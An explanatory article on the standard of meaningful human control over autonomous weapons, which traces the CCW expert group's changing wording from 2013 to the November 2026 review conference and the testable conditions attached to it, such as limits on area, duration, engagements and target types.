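# Shifting standards of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and the dispute over nonphysical control

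## What does it mean for a person to control a weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and strike a target without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, chiefly mines and defences against incoming missiles, and since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should restrict them. Much of the discussion is about "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners proposed in 2013, which requires people to have real rather than nominal control over each use of force. Some think that a person who programs a weapon, limits where and when it can operate and then sends it off is controlling it. Others think that control requires somebody who can still intervene as the weapon attacks.

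### From activation to strike

A loitering munition that attacks radars is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before it dives. Israel's Harpy is the best-known model. Long before any mission, engineers write its target profile, the description that the weapon matches against sensor data to pick targets. For this munition, the profile is the radio signal of certain enemy radars. In other weapons it may be a heat signature, a shape, a sound, or the speed and direction of a type of vehicle. An officer chooses an area and a length of time, and a crew launches the munition. Activation is the point after which the weapon needs no human help to select and strike targets. The munition flies to its area, its receiver picks up signals, and its software compares them with the profile. When a signal matches, the munition flies into the source and explodes.

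The officer chose a kind of target, an area and a period of time, but nobody chose that particular radar at that particular minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, considers this the central problem. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where it will happen.

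None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions and the close-in systems ships use to shoot down missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, such as bombs that follow a laser beam or GPS coordinates. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) use a military breakdown of an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A machine can take over any of them. A machine that tracks a vehicle a person has found and identified raises far fewer worries than one that finds the vehicle itself. Lundgren and Wood also warn against talk of machines "making decisions", since machines only execute processes. Governments have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and the choice affects which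 systems any rule would cover.

Soldiers and engineers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, selecting and striking. With a human in the loop, the machine may propose a target but doesn't strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation, usually because nobody can. Naval close-in defences commonly run with a human on the loop because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each burst of fire, though an operator can cancel the engagement. An autonomous weapon can therefore still be supervised. The US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood take as the standard one, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, and the ICRC reports that an operator supervises almost all autonomous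 weapons now in use and can intervene in real time.

Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's position at the moment of a strike, but not what that person understood or what people did earlier. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Richard Moyes, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense, even though that person is in the loop.

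### The law that applies to every weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. It binds states, armed groups and individuals, but not machines. Three of its rules come up constantly.

Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if its planners expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to reduce the harm. IHL also bans any weapon that its users cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law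 requires.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some states, including Türkiye, have not joined the protocol.

Autonomy makes these rules harder to apply because of the gap between activation and strike. A civilian vehicle that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target while it does so, and regains its protection when it returns to civilian work. A gunner who can see the vehicle can take account of that change, but someone who activates a weapon with "vehicle of this shape" in its target profile has to judge in advance whether the vehicles it strikes will be lawful targets. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess, at activation, every strike the weapon might carry out over the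 whole area and time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. It considers this feasible only under strict limits. Tanks, warships and military radars are easier cases because their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike.

### Geneva and the rule of consensus

The main forum for this debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty. Despite its name, the group is open to all member states, and diplomats do much of the talking. In 2023 the member states instructed the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a binding treaty. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch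 ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, or even a single phrase. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS ("lethal autonomous weapon systems", the official name) opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of meetings left, in den Bosch told delegates why he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters from the draft. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but carried on with the talks. "We are 128", he reminded the room, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts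 on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and the report could include only what all of them could agree to.

The group adopted that report the next day, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains a requirement of human judgement and control, but it is not a treaty. The group could only recommend that the members endorse its elements at their Review Conference in November and decide there, again by consensus, how to proceed. On the day the conference opened, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. If the CCW decided by vote, the supporters would probably win. Because it decides by consensus,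 any single opponent that is a party to the CCW can block negotiations there.

Governments also reach consensus more easily on wording they can read in different ways. Russia supported the September report and called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law. According to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it also said that states should decide for themselves what form that control takes.

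### What "control" leaves open

Two delegates who both favour human control may disagree about what people should control: the machine, the attack or the effects. Controlling the machine means controlling where it flies and whether it fires. Article 36, a London group, has asked instead for control "over individual attacks". Controlling the effects means controlling what the weapon ends up hitting and damaging. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep a prohibition on using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as international humanitarian law requires.

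A person can control a weapon's effects without controlling its movements, and vice versa. Suppose a crew confirms that a stretch of sea is empty of civilian shipping and activates a weapon there for twenty minutes against one class of warship. The crew may have firm control over the weapon's effects without steering it. A pilot who flies an armed drone perfectly over a crowded street, but has only a blurred picture on the screen, controls the machine but has much less control over its effects.

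A designer writes the target profile, a commander picks the area and time, and an operator watches a screen. Roff and Moyes accept that all of these people share control of the weapon, and that training and procurement contribute to it too. But they place the legal judgement about an attack at the tactical level, close to the fighting. In their view, an order from a strategic headquarters would not be enough, because the law expects a judgement on each attack and a distant commander knows too little about each one.

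Timing also matters because people make decisions before launch using the information they have then, which becomes more outdated the longer the weapon operates. For example, a soldier can surrender in seconds. Control during flight would allow a person to correct the decision, if the weapon is slow enough for a human to keep up. Roff and Moyes ask for a capacity for "timely" intervention, but they allow this to mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology. At the fast end, they allow that another system might have to intervene.

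People can control a weapon directly or nonphysically. Direct control means that a person steers, fires or can stop the weapon while it operates, by hand or over a remote link. In nonphysical control, people rely on what they design, program, decide and limit beforehand, and nobody acts on the weapon when it strikes. "Nonphysical control" is not a standard term in the literature. Diplomats usually say "indirect control", and the closest wording in Roff and Moyes is a passing remark that parts of a system may operate "outside of human physical control". The distinction is familiar in Geneva, however. On the last day of the GGE, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", in the words of the United Nations transcript.

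A person in or on the loop has direct control of a weapon, while a person out of the loop has at most nonphysical control. Almost every weapon is subject to some nonphysical control, if only because somebody designed and tested it. The dispute is over whether nonphysical control can ever be enough by itself. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for both kinds of measure. It included limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself. Under that wording, a weapon with a self-destruct timer but no way for a person to deactivate it could be acceptable.

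### Five weapons on the scale

| Weapon | How the target is chosen | What a person can do after firing or launch | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | The shooter aims at it | Nothing, but the bullet lands almost at once | Direct |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot picks it on a video feed | Steer, fire or hold fire while the link lasts | Direct |
| Artillery shell | The crew aims at a location | Nothing, for a flight that can last a minute or more | Direct until firing, none afterwards |
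| Radar-seeking loitering munition | A signal fits the target profile | On some models call it off, on others nothing | Nonphysical, sometimes with a direct veto |
| Sea mine | A passing ship sets off the sensor | Usually nothing, perhaps for months | Nonphysical |

An artillery shell is a difficult case for anyone who wants human control to last until impact. If a family walks into the target area while the shell is in the air, the crew can't stop or redirect it. Yet a plain shell is not an autonomous weapon, because people chose where and when it would strike, and it has no sensor that could change either.

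A drone pilot can be on another continent and still have direct control, as long as the radio link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the drone does what its programmers specified, which may be to turn back, land or continue. If it continues towards a target the pilot had already selected, it still falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Armed forces have used them under much looser restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the harm they caused, especially from landmines, led states to adopt treaties against them. Whether the current talks cover mines has been less clear. A 2024 draft of the talks' rolling text excluded both mines and remote-controlled munitions from its definition of autonomous weapons. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) agreed that the definition should exclude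 systems "under direct human control".

The degree of human control over a loitering munition can change with its settings. With a video link and an operator who must confirm each strike, it is in effect a remotely piloted drone with a built-in warhead. If the operator can only abort strikes, it becomes an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Without the link, it is more like a flying mine, and the only people controlling it are those who wrote its target profile and chose its area and flying time.

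## How did the wording of the standard change between 2013 and 2026?

People have defined "meaningful human control" differently since 2013, and whether a crew that launches a loitering munition without a video link has it depends on the definition. Governments in Geneva have never agreed to require "meaningful human control" in those words. They have drafted or adopted a series of substitutes that often differ by only a word or two, but the differences affect who could meet the standard and how long before a strike they could meet it.

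### Control over each attack

Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy towards fully autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credit the group with the phrase but point out that other discussions of such weapons also refer to human control, including a 2012 US Defense Department directive. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and argued that people should control when, where and how they use a weapon in each individual attack, what or whom they use it against, and with what effects.

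"Attack" is a legal term in IHL, and the rule on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A standard requiring human control over each attack therefore covers a decision that IHL already regulates. A standard requiring control over only the weapon or the operation would be much easier to satisfy. A manufacturer could cite test results to show that the weapon was under control, and a general could meet the standard for an operation by ordering the clearance of a whole province and leaving the rest to machines.

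In 2013 the members of the CCW also agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in May 2014, and meaningful human control became one of their main themes. At least nine states referred to the concept at that meeting, and at least 27 did so at the next one, in 2015, according to *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum for diplomats by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

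Those figures cover states that spoke of "appropriate" or "effective" control as well as "meaningful" control, and some of the 27 wanted only to explore the idea. At least a dozen states said outright that human control over the use of weapons was necessary, while at least 18 asked for further discussion. The Czech Republic did both. It wanted any decision to end a life to stay under meaningful human control, and said "the challenging part" was to establish what that would entail.

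### What would make control meaningful?

In March 2015, Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to define meaningful human control. They feared that without a definition the phrase would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, or that diplomats would write it into policy without knowing what it committed them to. They studied what its advocates had said and how people use weapons now, and insisted that any workable definition must fit current practice. Their test case is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and processors, and computers then guide the missile to the target. They take it as given that this pilot has meaningful human control, so a definition that required people to see their targets would be wrong.

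They arrived at three elements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Proper design, testing and training ensure that people can control the use of the weapon effectively.

None of the three elements expressly requires that anyone be able to intervene after launch. They apply to the "use" of weapons or the "action" a person takes, which are looser units than Article 36's individual attack. The loitering munition's crew could meet the standard if they had good information about the area and a well-tested weapon, but not if they knew little about the district they launched it over. The third element also depends on engineers and instructors who may never go near a battlefield, so the standard included some nonphysical control from early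 on.

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguished two reasons for wanting the standard. Some people see it as a principle that creates no new duty but guides the design and use of weapons so that armed forces can comply with existing law. Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a "maximalist" position, in which meaningful human control is a separate rule of war, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Under that rule, a weapon that could be used in compliance with every existing rule would still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it.

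Horowitz and Scharre found three objections to such a weapon in the literature. The first is that it might be impossible to hold anyone accountable after a malfunction. The second is that some decisions, such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, are moral judgements that people ought to make even if a machine could reach lawful results. The third is that a faulty autonomous weapon could strike many wrong targets, whereas a faulty shell goes astray only once. The first two objections are reasons to require a responsible person. The third is an engineering concern that better testing or a self-destruct timer would partly address.

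They sympathised with the first camp and thought the standard should focus on helping people comply with international law. Eleven years later, Türkiye took the same position in its closing statement to the GGE. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the references to control and judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL".

In 2016, Human Rights Watch took the maximalist side, asking states to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Like Article 36 before it, it demanded control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". It argued on moral grounds that human involvement in the decision acts as a check on killing, because people can feel empathy and machines can't. It also argued that control helps with accountability, because a commander who chooses when a weapon fires can be liable for an unlawful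 strike. If the law also required control, prosecutors could charge a commander for using a weapon without it, whether or not the weapon did anything unlawful.

The oldest precedent the group also found is a 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Human Rights Watch infers that mines become unacceptably dangerous without human control. But the same clause could also support the other side, since it permits a mine that nobody controls if its makers have limited how long it stays dangerous. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a better precedent for direct control because it bans antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote command. One party to the treaty explained that the soldier "assesses the situation and makes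 a deliberate decision".

### Questions left open on purpose

Roff and Moyes wrote their briefing for the same round of talks in April 2016. Their two premises rule out wholly uncontrolled force and blind button-pressing, but they acknowledged that these premises leave much undecided. They left open how far a person can be from an act in distance or time and still control it, how much human control engineers could program into a machine, and whether the limited control that soldiers have over existing weapons should set expectations for future ones.

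They left these questions open deliberately because they saw the phrase as leaving room for negotiation. They often shorten it to "human control", and in their view "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to define the control they want. They expected many of the answers to be political, with governments drawing the line where it suited their interests, and later events support that expectation.

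They were firm, however, that the unit of control is the attack, so a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They conceded that the law does not define in practical terms how large an attack can be. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has settled how close together those objects must be or how long the attack may last. Autonomous weapons make the problem harder. Suppose one is used against a single type of vehicle across a wide region for three days. A lawyer who reads the law broadly might call that a single attack, although the commander would know very little about the place where any particular strike happened.

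Roff and Moyes wanted the requirement of human control to prevent that kind of stretching. They thought it was not enough to tell states to comply with the law, because states can reinterpret its key terms as technology changes. Their answer is somewhat circular, because a standard that applies to each attack can't by itself determine how big an attack may be. Their stronger point is that a commander can predict less over a larger area and a longer time, and at some point the prediction is too poor to support a legal judgement. This limit does not depend on how lawyers define "attack", though Roff and Moyes put no number on it.

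Their list of what control requires goes beyond Horowitz and Scharre's. It includes predictable, reliable and transparent technology and accurate information for the user, but also timely human action, a potential for timely intervention, and accountability to some standard. Between March 2015 and April 2016, people sympathetic to the phrase "meaningful human control" had thus produced one version that the crew of a fire-and-forget weapon could meet and another that would depend on whether someone or something could still intervene.

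### The official substitutes

The GGE needed wording that every CCW member would accept. "Meaningful human control" was unlikely to be accepted, since the United States and Israel had already asked for "appropriate human judgment" instead. In 2018 and 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another, added in 2019, covers "human-machine interaction", which "may take various forms", can happen at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law.

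The principles were much weaker than the 2013 wording. "Interaction" sets no minimum level of human involvement and does not imply that the person is in control. A pilot who steers a drone interacts with it, but so does an engineer who entered a target profile five years earlier. The principles also referred to the weapon's life cycle instead of the individual attack, so governments that thought enough work before launch would suffice could cite them. The principles did settle that the human role was a means of complying with existing law, as Horowitz and Scharre's first camp had wanted.

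The Sixth Review Conference of December 2021 mandated further talks. GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes the mandate, under which the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group met twice in 2022 without settling the standard. For the 2023 session, fourteen delegations, mostly from Latin America, submitted a complete draft treaty that would have become the CCW's sixth protocol. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it alongside successive drafts of that year's report, from 25 April to an advance version of the final text on 24 May. The group did not adopt the protocol, but its report accepted that control over these weapons was needed to uphold international law, and that states should, when necessary, restrict the weapons' targets and operation. This returned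 the word "control" to an agreed text, though still as a means of obeying existing rules.

The rolling text was the group's first draft of elements for an instrument, so its wording mattered more. The July 2024 version uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". "Involvement" is hardly stronger than "interaction", since even ordering spare parts is a form of involvement. "Judgement" is a stronger requirement because someone has to consider whether the use of force is lawful and right, but a person can do that without having any power to stop a strike.

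Later in 2024, "control" replaced "involvement", making the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording lasted for more than a year. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a background paper by the chair with the phrase in its title, and *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) still quoted it from the rolling text in March 2026. No other official wording had come so close to the 2013 proposal. The new phrase required humans both to exercise judgement and to have power over the weapon.

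However, the qualifier had changed from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate". "Meaningful" suggests a minimum below which control is only nominal, whereas "context-appropriate" suggests that the control required varies with the situation, so that people must exercise much more of it in a crowded town than on an empty stretch of sea. Some variation is sensible, and Roff and Moyes had made a similar point about commanders' information. But a government can also use the term to justify less control, for instance by arguing that jamming or the speed of incoming missiles makes very little control appropriate.

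On 28 January 2026, the chair presented his latest revisions to observers at an online consultation. The text still included the words "judgement and control", but Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, complained that it no longer included language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Without that language, the text gave less indication of what "judgement and control" required.

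### The words adopted in September 2026

The first draft of the group's final report, which den Bosch circulated on 7 July 2026, used "human judgement and control" and dropped "context-appropriate". The deletion could help either side, because governments might have used the term to excuse weak control in difficult conditions, while campaigners could have used it to demand more control where civilians were at risk. In August the ICRC nonetheless commended the elements in the draft, saying they captured much of the substance of three years' discussion and reflected areas of convergence.

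At the final session, which opened with a revised draft and ended on 4 September, the chair proposed "control and human judgement", reversing the order of the nouns in July's "human judgement and control". A reader naturally takes "human" in the July wording to cover both nouns. In the new wording it applies only to judgement, so the control could in principle be anything that keeps a weapon within its limits, including its own software.

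The adopted report kept this order. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch used the same phrase the following week when he presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the report requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict" and specifies how people are to exercise them, with relevant measures. A wider set of risk-reduction measures is based on a further requirement, that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement is closer to control over effects than to control over the machine.

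| Date | Text | Words for the human role | Added or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Article 36's paper on British policy | "meaningful human control" over individual attacks | The starting point, with a floor and a unit |
| 2018–2019 | CCW guiding principles | "human-machine interaction" | Lost "meaningful", "control" and the individual attack; added the weapon's life cycle |
| May 2023 | GGE report | Control needed to uphold international law | "Control" returned, as a means of complying with existing rules |
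| July 2024 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Added judgement and a sliding scale; lost "control" |
| Late 2024 to March 2026 | Rolling text | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control" replaced "involvement" |
| 7 July 2026 | First draft of the GGE's final report | "human judgement and control" | Lost "context-appropriate" |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted GGE report | "control and human judgement" | Order reversed, so that "human" may no longer cover "control" |

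The wording shifted back and forth. The official text dropped "control" in 2019, restored it in 2023, dropped it again in the July 2024 draft and restored it within months. Governments never restored the word "meaningful". The 2026 formula is stronger than the 2019 one, under which almost any contact between a person and a machine might have qualified, but it is looser, at least in its grammar, than the 2025 rolling text.

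The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on 5 September and called it an important step. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public, though campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for stalling. Britain called the report a significant milestone. Austria's reaction was more mixed. Its delegation told the preparatory committee that the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. In August, the ICRC had praised the text as it stood before those changes.

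Austria and Russia had both joined the consensus on the report, but they disagreed about what should follow. Austria wanted the agreed elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and warned that another mandate only to hold discussions would solve nothing. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Supporters of those two positions met at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to some formal meetings being cancelled, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

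At the start of the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A dozen wanted to finish negotiations within a year. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covered these weapons.

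Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the successive wordings of the proposal in detail, though Løvold favours a treaty and the account of closed meetings relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. "Consider and formulate", the language of the GGE's existing mandate, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Choosing it would have meant continuing the same work after three years. Another bracketed passage would have had the new instrument mainly clarify or codify existing law, and develop new rules only "where necessary".

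On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". The term seemed to confuse everyone, since the CCW is itself a framework convention with protocols attached. During the night, supporters of a treaty conceded to a series of weaker versions: a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft contained only a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

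At talks that ended on 21 November 2026, CCW members gave the GGE a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end, again by consensus, whether that instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. CCW members had already used the verb in 2021, when they asked the group to "elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 they asked it to formulate elements of an instrument. The 2026 request for the instrument itself is a real advance, though a small one after five years.

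Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called it a significant step forward and a sign that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, as Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported. The ministry conceded that the consensus rule had prevented the binding mandate most states wanted, and that the main work still lay ahead. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

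Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armed forces are already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. According to Jurist, the ICRC asked that these rules preserve "meaningful human control", the phrase used in 2013. Some observers and former military officers suggested that states consider leaving the CCW for a forum where no single country has a veto.

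The work stays in Geneva for now, and the wording on control may change again. The GGE recommended its elements in September without prejudice to the result of future discussions.

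## Which measurable conditions were attached to control, and which were dropped?

Engineers can't test a phrase like "control and human judgement", so the drafts in Geneva paired it with more specific measures. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS has five. States should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. Those responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting its types of target, area, time in operation and number of engagements (separate strikes). The weapon should not be able to make significant changes to its own mission parameters. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. States should keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

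An inspector could check most of these conditions in some way. Over the next nine months, delegates weakened or removed some of them and restored others from earlier drafts.

### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

Limits are the simplest conditions to check because they are settings. An engineer can fly the weapon to the edge of its permitted area and see whether it turns back. The test should be repeated with satellite navigation jammed, because a weapon that cannot determine its position cannot detect that it has left the area. A timer or a strike counter is even easier to test. Limits on target types are harder because the software only compares sensor data with a target profile, and a bus may resemble a troop carrier. Testers have to present the weapon with both real targets and objects that resemble them, and count the mistakes.

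An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much the limits can do. A weapon searches 400 km² that holds on average 0.5 look-alike objects per km², and it misclassifies 1% of them as targets. The expected number of false matches is:

400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2

If false matches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87%. Cutting the area to 50 km² leaves 25 look-alikes and 0.25 expected false matches, which lowers that chance to about 22%. The chance falls because the weapon encounters fewer look-alikes, although its ability to tell objects apart is unchanged.

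A cap of one engagement limits the harm, because the weapon can act on only one false match, but it does not reduce the number of false matches or make the single strike more accurate. If the 400 km² also contains two real targets and the weapon attacks the first match it finds, the strike has a more than 40% chance of hitting the wrong object.

The calculation counts vehicles at one moment, but they move. If traffic replaced all the look-alikes every hour, a six-hour search would meet about six times as many, which is a reason to limit duration as well as area. The 1% figure comes from tests, and an enemy will use decoys that the testers did not anticipate. Errors also cluster. Software that mistakes one model of bus for a missile launcher will probably do so with every bus of that model, and an area that averages 0.5 objects per km² may include a crowded village. The calculation counts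 mistakes but not casualties, so it treats hitting an empty lorry the same as hitting a full bus. It also ignores targets that the software identifies correctly but that are unlawful to strike, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering. And if the cap applies to each weapon separately, an officer who launches fifty of them has permitted fifty strikes.

The July 2026 draft still included the cap on the number of engagements. In a statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep it. The chair's suggested amendments, circulated in early August, covered target types, duration, area and the scale of operations, but dropped the number of engagements. On 2 September an observer organisation asked him to restore the cap, and called such parameters "important practical safeguards", according to the United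 Nations transcript.

"Scale" may well include the number of strikes, but it doesn't give an inspector a limit to check. A low cap would cripple a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles, but that is not a strong objection to the December wording, which set no figure and would have allowed a high cap for defensive systems. Delegates negotiated these paragraphs in informal evening sessions. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair did not mention the cap when he summarised the adopted report a week later.

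### Military objectives "by nature"

An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, purpose, use or location. Tanks, missiles, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers is one only through its use. Because an object's nature rarely changes while a weapon is in flight, the ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

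Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature may be the most practical of the legal conditions. A lawyer can review the target profile before launch, remove anything that does not qualify, and expect most of those judgments to remain valid for the whole flight. The limit also addresses a case that the calculation above could not, in which the weapon correctly identifies the bus but hits it an hour after the soldiers got off.

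The restriction to targets that are military by nature disappeared over several drafts. The ICRC says it appeared in the May and December 2025 versions, but the December text has only "military objects", without "by nature". This limit is much weaker, because a bus might count as a military object while soldiers are aboard. By July 2026 the weaker limit was gone too. In August the ICRC proposed adding that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". It warned that the omission, together with the lack of any ban on weapons that target people, significantly undermined the whole set of elements. The chair did not mention any such addition when he presented his revised draft on 3 September.

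The ICRC's rule would significantly limit how armed forces could use autonomous weapons, because much of what they attack is military only by use or location, such as lorries full of ammunition, a bridge on a supply route or a house with a gun position in it. They could still attack all of these, but a person would have to pick the target.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Limits restrict where and when a weapon can do harm. Another group of conditions concerns the weapon itself, and delegates argued over it until the last days of the session. On 3 September, Nottingham University, an observer, proposed a definition for each of the four terms, according to United Nations transcripts.

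Under these definitions, reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the effects people anticipate. Testers estimate it by running trials, and they need many trials to establish a low error rate. For example, 300 trials without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for conditions like those in the trials.

Predictability means that people can anticipate the weapon's behaviour under foreseeable conditions. One way to check would be to have the crew write down before each trial what the weapon will strike and what it will ignore, then compare their predictions with what it does. A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, as with a missile that always veers ten metres to the left. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 is fairly reliable, but its failures are unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance which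 cases it will get wrong.

Traceability requires people to keep enough records to reconstruct the weapon's inputs and actions. One could test this by giving an investigator the records of a trial strike and asking what happened. A loitering munition destroys its onboard records when it explodes, so one without a radio link to transmit them beforehand would have trouble meeting this condition.

Explainability, the hardest of the four, means that people can understand why the weapon produced a given result. For a radar-seeking munition, the explanation is simply that the signal was on the list. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini treat explainability as a design requirement but concede that users cannot readily see how deep neural networks process information. They thought meaningful control over the more advanced AI-based weapons would remain difficult until research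 on explainable AI made significant breakthroughs.

Pakistan gave delegates the clearest explanation of why all four terms matter. Control depends on someone judging, before an attack, that its effects will be lawful. Nobody can make that judgement about an unpredictable weapon, and the judgement is worth little if the weapon behaves inconsistently. If something goes wrong, investigators need records and an explanation to establish who was responsible. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan called the four terms "the load-bearing connection" between the paragraphs on control and those on accountability.

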